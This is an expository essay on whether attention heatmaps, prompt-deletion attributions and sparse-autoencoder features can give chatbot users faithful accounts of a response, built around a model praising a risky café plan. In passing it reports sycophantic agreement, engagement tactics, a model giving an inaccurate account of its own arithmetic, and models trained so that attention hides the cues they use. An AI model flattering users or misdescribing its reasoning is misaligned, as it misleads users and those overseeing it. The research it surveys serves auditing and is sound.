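# Using interpretability outputs to show users how a model reached its response

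## How a model computes a response and what a display can show

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a chatbot, a large language model turns the user's text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer using arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. Researchers can record these numbers along the way. They mostly do so to find faults in a model or check it for dangerous tendencies, but some have proposed showing the readings to ordinary users too. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, argued that chatbots need dashboards beside the conversation, much as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They called their essay speculative and had run no user studies. The idea has not spread widely since. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as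 New Modes of Interactivity*, list eleven existing interfaces to model internals and count only three as meant for lay users.

A display is any picture, gauge or text that software computes at least partly from a model's internal values and shows to a user. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they will put all their savings into a friend's café, and the chatbot calls it a wonderful idea. The user wants to know why it gave that answer. The cause may have been details about the business mentioned earlier in the chat, the user's obvious excitement, or a tendency to praise any plan that the model acquired in training. Any of these could produce the same reply, so the user can't identify the cause by rereading it. A display based on the model's internal values might help the user tell these causes apart.

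### From text to the next token

Software first splits the user's message into tokens, which are words, parts of words and special characters. The model then looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. That row is the token's first activation. An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer, which passes the activations through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

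$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the activations that enter the layer and $h'_\ell$ for the same activations once the attention part has added its contribution. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The plus signs matter most here. A layer adds to a token's activation and does not overwrite it, so the activation at any depth is the original table row plus everything the layers have written so far. That is why researchers can ask what one component contributed.

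In each layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes information within each token's position, and attention moves information between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). At the position where the café reply begins, the model's activation contains no information about "savings" until attention moves it there.

Attention consists of many heads working side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the steps. From the activation of the current token $i$, a head computes a short list of numbers called a query, $q_i$. From the current token and each earlier token $j$, it computes a key, $k_j$. It then multiplies query and key together, scales the result and converts the scores into shares:

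$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query, and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1. The weights for one head and one current token add up to 1. The head then computes another list, the value, from each token's activation. It multiplies each value by that token's weight and sums the results. Finally, it applies one more transformation to the sum and adds the result to the current token's activation.

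An attention head separately determines where to take information from and what information to take. An attention weight of 0.6 on "savings" shows only where the information comes from. The information itself might be the idea of money, or of risk, or merely the fact that the word is a plural noun.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a separate fixed list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each of those tokens a score. A formula of the same form as the one above turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, such as "wonderful", according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

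A 200-token reply takes 200 such runs, so an answer to "why did it say that?" has to explain a particular token or set of tokens. The most obvious token may be the wrong one to examine, because the model may have settled on it earlier. Lindsey and colleagues studied a rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the planned rhyme word "rabbit" already present in the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the café reply, the model might likewise settle on approval well before it writes "wonderful". Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a computation explain one token, and that summarising what produced a longer stretch of text remains hard.

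### Where a display can take a reading

Attention weights are the easiest to show because they are already shares between 0 and 1, one for each head and pair of tokens. A display can use them to shade the words of the user's message.

Activations hold much more information and are far harder to read. A hypothetical model with 80 layers and activations 8,000 numbers long would produce 640,000 numbers per token, or 160 million for a 50-token message and a 200-token reply. Nobody reads these directly. Instead, researchers search the activations for directions, which are particular mixtures of the numbers that are associated with something a person can name. One way to do this is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations, such as whether the user is happy. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes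 to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers.

A display can also show causal paths, or which activations influenced which others on the way to the output. A diagram of these paths has components or concepts as nodes, with arrows that might run from "savings" through something like "big life decision" to "wonderful". To find a causal path, someone has to estimate what would have changed if an earlier value had been different, whereas software can copy the other two readings from the model's memory.

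### Reading a value and changing it

A reading records a value in the model without changing the computation. In an intervention, researchers change the value, continue the computation, and check whether the response changes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude names the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Claude answers Austin, and its activations contain a representation of Texas before it answers. That representation could be a by-product, since a model may well represent Texas whenever Dallas comes up. To test this, the researchers replaced it with a representation of California. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step.

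Readings without such a test can mislead. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. By the final step, probes could read features of the solution from the network's activations with about 90% accuracy. Yet deleting the directions the probes had found reduced performance only slightly, about as much as deleting random ones. The activations contained the information, but the network did not depend much on it in that form. This network is not a chatbot, but earlier work on language models had reached the same conclusion. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's representations and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered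 to the task.

Suppose a display shows the café user that the model represented their excitement. It very likely did, because the excitement is plain from the message. To learn whether that representation led to the praise, someone would have to remove the direction that encodes excitement, run the model again and check whether the response still contains the praise. They would also have to remove a random direction for comparison, since any damage to the model can change its output.

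Interventions also have limits. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined a question very close to the café case, involving a model's tendency to agree with users whatever the merits. Going along with the user and agreeing on the facts occupied separate regions of the activations, so a reading could distinguish them. But a simple intervention, which added a fixed list of numbers to the activations, affected both alike. Finer interventions, such as those on single attention heads, may do better. Even a successful intervention shows only that a value mattered. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model refuse more or less often, but Barez and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out other representations of refusal that researchers haven't found.

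### Who can take the readings

All of this requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, or the help of someone who has them. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can run it and record every activation. Sawant and Krejčí describe a free software library, TransformerLens, that can store, alter or delete activations while the model runs.

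The most widely used chatbots run on closed models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) notes that the programming interfaces to such models give outsiders at most the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, and that those for the Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide even these. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations use only the model's outputs.

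Chlenski and colleagues tested whether an open model could stand in for a closed one, using yes-or-no questions about short passages. They compared how strongly different models leaned towards yes, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how much each model's leaning changed. Between open and closed models, the median agreement was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences, on a scale where 1 means that one model's values perfectly predict the other's. Some of this gap arose because the models agreed on the right answer. Among questions that both answered correctly, agreement was higher for the effects of deleting sentences than for the answers. An overall agreement of 0.40 is still a weak basis for telling someone why a different model praised their café. In practice, the user either runs an open model at home or relies on the provider to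 take the readings and decide how to present them.

### What counts as an account

An account of a response is an explanation, in words or a picture, of what in the prompt and the model caused it. The account is faithful if it matches the computation that took place. An account can be plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader, without being faithful.

A model can clearly explain a method that would give the right answer but that it didn't use. When Claude correctly added 36 and 59 and was asked how, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers instead found parallel paths inside the model, one of which estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. This is one reason to examine the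 activations rather than rely on the model's explanations of itself.

Nobody can check an explanation's faithfulness directly, because nobody has a readable version of the model's true computation to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can differ across tasks and models. One such test, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is based on the idea that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. The café user could try this by sending the same plan in a neutral message, which should get a less enthusiastic reply if excitement drove the praise. Another test is to scramble the model's weights and run the explanation method again. If the output stays the same, the method was not explaining the model.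 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses this test and adopts the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

A faithful account can still leave out most of what mattered, so completeness is separate from faithfulness. For example, "The reply drew on what you said about the location" could be true but incomplete if the model would have responded favorably to any location. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

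The user also has to be able to understand what the display shows. The 160 million numbers record the activations about as faithfully and completely as anyone could want, but they are no use to the person with the savings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a subtler version of this problem, in which a model translates activations into text that a second model can decode but that has become a private code no human can read.

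The last property is independence from engagement goals. An engagement goal is the aim of winning the user's approval, time or return visits. A company can hold such a goal, or training can build it into a model, for example through users' ratings. Companies disown some of these goals. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Its advertising principles repeat the statement about time spent. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Returning to a useful product is not harmful in itself, so *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, looks for tactics that prolong the chat, invite return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for, such as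 cliffhangers and guilt about absence. Praise for a café does not fit that list well, but winning approval is also an engagement goal. In the same 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledges that an update earlier that year made ChatGPT too agreeable and that it withdrew the update.

Independence here applies to the account of the response, not to the response itself. Even if an engagement goal shaped the whole café reply, an independent account would show that it did. A display could also show accurate readings without being independent, if someone picked those readings because they make the chatbot look thoughtful.

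The question is whether a display of attention weights, activations or causal paths can give an ordinary user a true account of a response, and whether that account is free of the goal of keeping the user engaged. The same training produced a chatbot's sentences and its attention weights, and for most chatbots the company that wants the user back would also build the display. People might still expect the answer to be yes, because users rate only the sentences.

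## Attention patterns

For years, researchers treated a picture of attention weights as an explanation of a model's output. Papers usually write an attention head's calculation for every token in a text at once:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of the head's queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The product $QK^\top$ is a square grid of scores, with a row for each current token and a column for each token it could draw on. In a chatbot, software blanks out the columns for later tokens, because that text doesn't exist yet. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, stops the scores from growing just because the queries are long. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and multiplying by $V$ mixes the values in those proportions.

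A heatmap shows the grid after softmax. For text, software usually lays one row over the words and shows each weight as colour saturation, as *AttViz* (2020) describes. For the café reply, it could lay the row for the position just before "wonderful" over the user's message.

### Choosing what to draw

Every head in every layer has its own grid of attention weights. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, which has 1,152 weights for a single pair of tokens. Whoever designs the display has to pick one of these weights or combine them.

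The choice of attention head can change the explanation a user sees. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave the small language model Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for one player's shortest field goal. A head in layer 19 put high weight on "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the player's three field goals. Heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weight on apparently unrelated parts of the report. All three heatmaps accurately show attention weights from the same response. Averaging over all the heads avoids this choice, but here the average was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

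A head also doesn't necessarily do one job that a caption could name. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of much simpler heads to substitute for attention layers. About a quarter of the simple behaviours they extracted were spread over several of the original heads. They also cite earlier work that tried to interpret the heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and failed for more than 90% of them.

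Designers also choose how to scale the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided each head's weights by its largest one before drawing them. This is reasonable for comparing patterns, but it makes each head's top word fully bright whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.05.

The way attention weights are displayed also matters to readers. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) showed five medical experts the attention weights of a transformer that sorts research articles by study type. The weights came from the last layer and were averaged over heads. The experts mostly found the highlighted words unhelpful, but on systematic reviews the average rating was 2.58 out of 5 with shading and 1.75 with bars.

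### A bright word can contribute little

Suppose one head gives three words in the café message scores of 2, 1 and 0 after scaling. Softmax computes $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, then divides each by their sum, 11.11. Suppose also the value vector computed from the first word has length 0.1, while the other two have length 1.

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Length of value | Size of contribution |
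|---|---|---|---|---|
| savings | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| café | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| excited | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The heatmap would show "savings" as by far the brightest word, even though the word contributes least, because the formula multiplies weights by values and the heatmap shows only the weights.

An obvious fix is to plot the last column instead. He et al. do something similar with their simplified heads, whose values are single numbers, so a head's output is exactly the sum of weight times value over the earlier tokens. In an ordinary head, each value is a list of numbers. Two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what remains. The size of a contribution is a better guide to a token's effect on the reply than the attention weight is, but it doesn't measure that effect.

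This matters in practice because many heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. One of the simplified heads that He and colleagues found just attends to the marker that opens the text, which no user typed. The formula suggests this could be harmless. The weights must add up to 1, so a head can't set them all to zero when it has nothing to gather. But if the first token's value is short, like that of "savings" in the table, putting the weight there adds little to the head's output.

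If the designer leaves the marker in, the user's whole message looks dim, but cropping the marker out and rescaling the colours makes small leftover weights look decisive.

### The debate of 2019 and 2020

The best-known challenge to attention heatmaps, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), came before chatbots. Jain and Wallace mostly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running memory. These networks read in both directions and had a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diabetes from hospital notes.

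If attention weights show what was responsible for a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out, which measures how far the output moves when the word is removed. They measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On long film reviews, $\tau$ was about 0.37 between attention and gradients and 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, $\tau$ never exceeded 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

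In a much simpler network, which processed each word separately before applying attention, attention weights had a correlation of about 0.65 with gradients on the same film reviews. This suggests why the correlation was weaker in the recurrent network, where each position already contains information from neighbouring words when attention weighs it. A heatmap therefore shades a single word to show a weight that applies to a mixture of words.

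Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. They shuffled the weights at random, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and an alternative highlighted "was", but the model classed the review as negative with equal confidence. Such alternatives were easy to find for most tasks. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few strongly indicative words determined the prediction.

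Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on rankings convincing but not the alternative heatmaps. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights after training, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced those heatmaps. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust while keeping one output unchanged, so it is unsurprising that another combination works. The original explanation could also still be true even if a second one is possible.

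They then ran four tests of their own on the same kind of recurrent network:

- They forced all the weights to be equal. On two news tasks, accuracy barely moved, so attention had little to explain there in the first place.
- They retrained the same model from different random starting points. On short film reviews the weights hardly changed, but for patients without diabetes they varied a lot with no adversary involved.
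- They passed the trained weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.75 out of 1, against 0.70 when it learned its own weights and 0.40 with equal ones. The borrowed weights evidently held real information about which words matter.
- They trained whole new models to copy the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. This worked, though the heatmaps were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. Weights from these models mostly made poor guides for the simpler network, with a score of 0.50 on diabetes.

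The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that their own results should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. A user who asks why a chatbot praised their café wants a faithful explanation.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why people still debated attention as an explanation when methods already existed for finding which input words mattered. Some of these methods use gradients, some pass the output's score backwards through the layers and divide it among the words, and some remove words. They typically take account of the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step along it. Bastings and Filippova had developers in mind and allowed that attention might serve other people and purposes.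 They mention a study in which attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster, though that is a different purpose from telling users what caused a reply.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also showed that developers can train models, including transformers, so that their attention hides words the models rely on. They then showed three graduate students short biographies that recurrent networks had labelled as physician or surgeon. The networks used gender, and their accuracy fell from about 96% to 93% without the gendered words. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when ordinary attention was highlighted, but none when the altered attention was. They still rated the altered highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones.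 The sample was tiny, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

Heatmaps that accurately show a model's attention can also mislead users. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people expected a model to answer a question about an image correctly when its attention fell on relevant areas, but seeing the attention did not help them predict whether it would be right.

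### Deleting parts of the prompt

The most direct way to find out whether a phrase mattered is to take it away. If $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the response and $s$ some part of the prompt, the effect of $s$ is

$$\Delta_s = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } s)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that exact response. A large positive $\Delta_s$ means the response becomes much less likely once $s$ is gone. For the café reply, someone could remove "I'm so excited" and recompute the probability of the praise. This is an intervention, on the prompt and not on an internal value.

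*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool built around this idea. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini has to say whether a restaurant suits a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The model correctly answers no, and the user wants to know whether it did so for the right reason.

The user divides the text into segments, by sentence or by selecting phrases, and sets a rule for recognising the answer, such as "contains no". CafGa deletes random combinations of segments, runs each altered prompt through the model ten times and counts how often the answer still appears. From these counts it estimates a Shapley value for each segment, which is the average difference the segment makes across combinations of the others. This averaging helps when segments depend on each other, as "only dish" and "raw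 meat" do here. CafGa shows the results as a heatmap.

CafGa also checks its own heatmap by deleting the highest-scoring segments first and plotting how quickly the prediction changes. With whole sentences as segments, the example scored 0.77 on this kind of check. When the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", the score rose to 0.96.

Ten people, six with machine learning experience, tried the tool. The four novices rated its ease of use 3.0 out of 7 and the other six rated it 5.0, but both groups found it helpful for understanding the model (6.3 and 5.8, respectively). Four experts then compared heatmaps from these sessions with two kinds that were segmented automatically, and chose the human-made ones 64% of the time. Nobody tested whether the heatmaps helped people predict what the model would do, which matters because Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) found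 in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that popular word-level explanations of a transformer classifier did not help people edit a text to lower the classifier's confidence.

CafGa generates its heatmap by querying the model, without access to its internals, so the heatmap doesn't show what happens inside the model. This approach has the major practical advantage of working on closed models, but each explanation requires a large number of queries.

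Deletion also has weaknesses. Bastings and Filippova point out that a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can change because the prompt has become strange. Deletion can also understate the influence of repeated information. If the café user mentions their excitement three times, removing one mention may change nothing, even though the excitement as a whole matters a great deal.

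### Predicting the effects from attention

The debate of 2019 and 2020 was mostly about recurrent networks with one attention layer. Chatbots have many layers, each with many heads, and newer work examines the narrower question of whether attention weights can predict what deletion would do.

Simple averages of attention weights are unreliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that averaging over heads had worked nearly as well as deletion for some transformers but very badly for others. In their own tests, it worked badly for Phi-3.5-mini.

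Their solution, called AT2, keeps the heads separate and learns how far to rely on each. The score of a part $s$ of the prompt is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$ while the model writes the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a fixed coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, blocked random parts of each prompt 32 times and measured how the probability of the response changed. After that, scoring a new response needs no deletions and takes less than half the time of one run of the model.

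AT2 roughly matched methods that perform many deletions for every response, even on Phi-3.5-mini. It could also trace an answer back to sentences in a model's visible reasoning. In a question-answering test where most of the supplied passages were irrelevant, keeping only the passages with high scores improved the answers, which is decent evidence that the scores reflect what the model uses.

Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to models that reason about images, such as diagrams and screenshots. They blocked regions of an image and checked how well different scores predicted the effect. Their learned combination of heads scored about 0.70, plain averages about 0.40, and random scores about 0.30, which is oddly high for a measure based on correlation. Plain averages therefore did only slightly better than random scores. The learned version took about 0.02 seconds per ten tokens, fast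 enough to update while the user watches the model reason. A comparably accurate method based on passing scores backwards took over two seconds.

The attention weights do contain the information people hoped to see in them, at least in these models, which all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Extracting it first requires actually deleting parts of prompts. Both methods also learn by maximising correlation, which rewards ranking the parts of a prompt correctly but not estimating the size of each effect. A heatmap of these scores can therefore show which phrase probably mattered most, but not whether it mattered much.

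### Training a model to use less attention

All of these methods take the model as it is. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model so that there would be less to interpret. They added a gate to the standard formula:

$$\left[A \odot \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right]V$$

$A$ is a grid of zeros and ones that act as gates, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. A zero removes the connection between two tokens, whereas softmax alone always leaves it some weight. The model uses the same queries and keys to compute the probability that each gate is open. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's error at predicting text close to its original level. Because a row no longer has to add up to 1, a head can gather no information at all.

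GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44%. Both predicted text almost as well as before, and OLMo largely kept its performance on other tests. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. The reduction in heads was smaller on other tasks, between 1.4-fold and 4.5-fold. Sparser attention also simplified attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other.

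A heatmap from such a model would improve on an ordinary one because a blank word really would be one that the head took nothing from. It would still leave out the values, and Draye and colleagues warn against treating the sparse connections as a complete explanation. A bigger problem is that retraining produces a different model, whose heatmaps might not describe the original's replies, so a provider would have to run the retrained model as the actual chatbot. The training texts were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, and many chats are much longer.

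### An attention display of the café reply

Suppose the provider of the café chatbot shows the user an ordinary heatmap for the position just before "wonderful", and "excited" is the brightest word. If the display names the layer and head, the user learns only that this head gave its largest weight to the position of "excited". They don't learn what information the head took from there or whether that information affected the reply. By the middle layers, the activation at "excited" may also contain much of the surrounding sentence, so the heatmap only approximately shows which words the information came from. And if earlier computation had already determined that the reply would be approving, the heatmap shows the wrong step.

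If training gave the model a tendency to praise any plan, the heatmap can't show it, because no word in the message stands for that tendency. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so some words will be brighter than others whatever caused the praise. The user could easily conclude that the chatbot was echoing their mood when an unemotional message would have got the same praise. AT2's scores have the same problem because they only rank the parts of the message.

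Deleting parts of a message could reveal whether they influenced the response. If a chatbot still praises a user's business after the user removes every expression of excitement from the message, and then the details about the business, the message probably had little to do with the praise. The user can try this on any chatbot by editing the message and asking several times in fresh chats. A good attention display could save some effort by suggesting which words to remove first.

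## Feature activations and their labels

Activations might show a habit such as praising every plan, which an attention heatmap can't show because it only highlights words in the conversation. If the model represents praise while it writes the café reply, software could detect this and show the user the word "praise". The hard parts are finding the representation of praise among thousands of numbers and checking that the word is right.

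### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious things to label are neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Many of them respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

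$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is an activation of $n$ numbers, $f_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, and $a_j$ is how much of that concept is present. The number of concepts, $m$, is much larger than $n$, but nearly all the $a_j$ are zero for any one token.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers but had to represent three concepts: money as (1, 0), praise as (−0.5, 0.87) and excitement as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is negative for both praise and excitement, so no single label fits it. If only one concept is present, the two numbers together identify it, so (−1, 1.74) must be praise at strength 2.

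### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train, separately from the language model, to find such directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate copy of the original:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

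Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores how well $x$ matches one feature, $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the score, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant. The list $z$ is often 16 to 64 times as long as $x$.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

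The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

In the two-number example, the encoder's rows can be the three directions. It then scores the activation (−1, 1.74) at about −1 for money, 2 for praise and −1 for excitement. ReLU leaves only praise, and the decoder recovers the activation almost exactly. But if money and praise are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.74). Because their overlapping directions interfere with each other, the encoder scores each at only 1, and the decoder returns half of the original activation.

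The loss doesn't measure meaning or how the model uses the activation. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description will use the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally be considered decent. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. Real activations have more structure than random directions, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it gives a reason to doubt that a dictionary will contain a rare concept just because it reconstructs activations well.

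### From activation to screen

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a display called SAEfarer for a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. The software takes the 768 numbers that the model holds for each token at one layer and runs them through an autoencoder with 6,144 features, of which exactly eight can be active at a time. Because the features come from a single chosen layer, a concept that the model represents only at other layers will not appear. The number eight is also a choice, and every token gets eight features whether describing it takes three or thirty.

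Part of the activation is lost here. The exact equation is

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on real language models, trained autoencoders explained about 85% of the variance. The missing 15% is a measure of size, not importance, and the model may depend heavily on something in it. A list of features with no entry for $\varepsilon$ looks complete when it isn't.

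The software then ranks the features, because even at eight per token, a 200-token reply produces 1,600 feature activations. SAEfarer ranks them by how they relate to the classifier's results. For example, a user can find the features that appear most often in science articles that the model misclassified as business. A chatbot's reply has no correct topic label to check against, so the easy choice would be to put the strongest or most closely associated features first.

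That ordering can put a feature that affected the response far down the list. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by a statistical measure of how closely each one's activation tracked the answer across many prompts. Deleting the top feature barely changed the probability, while deleting the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the 23rd had been lowering it. They chose this case afterwards because it shows the contrast well, but a display of the top five features would have omitted the 23rd.

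SAEfarer then shows passages that activate a feature and leaves users to work out the concept. An ordinary user needs a label, which usually comes from another language model. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) sort documents into groups by how strongly they activate a feature, including a group that doesn't activate it at all. They sample ten documents across the groups, cut each to a short snippet, and mark the tokens where the feature is active. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then describes the pattern in at most 20 words. The display later looks up this label in a table rather than generating a new one for the conversation on the screen.

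One way to score a label is to give it to a model along with 50 documents and ask which activation group each document came from. The score is the rank correlation between the model's guesses and the correct groups, where 1 is perfect. Other researchers ask a model to identify which marked tokens activate the feature, or to predict the activation at every token. All these scores measure whether the label matches the text that activates the feature, not how the feature affects the output of the model being interpreted.

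Finally, the display highlights tokens. SAEfarer draws a coloured line under each one according to the feature's activation. As with attention, the highlighted position holds information from elsewhere in the text, so the highlighted word may not be what activated the feature. Five PhD students who already knew what a sparse autoencoder was ran into this problem when they tried SAEfarer. They found the rankings helpful but often asked to see the whole article because the snippets left out context. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box could produce different activations from those in the original article.

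### Do features fire when their labels fit?

A user who sees no "praise" feature can safely conclude that the model wasn't representing praise only if the feature reliably fires when praise is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this kind of reliability in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones and checked whether the feature fired on the new ones.

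The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 remained after they removed rare features and those that stopped firing when the passages were shortened. Of these, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Most of them fired reliably, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages on which a feature had failed to fire as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples, so the quality of the passages does not explain the failures. The 6% failure rate may be too low an estimate for a display, because these features had already passed several filters. Larger dictionaries also did worse on average.

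One known cause is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing an algebra passage with both at strength 1 adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. If training instead tilts the algebra direction halfway towards mathematics, the algebra feature alone can describe the same activation at strength 1.41, which adds only 1.41. Training therefore favours switching "mathematics" off for algebra, even though algebra is mathematics. Similarly, a "praise" feature might be inactive in the café reply because a feature for praising business ideas has absorbed it.

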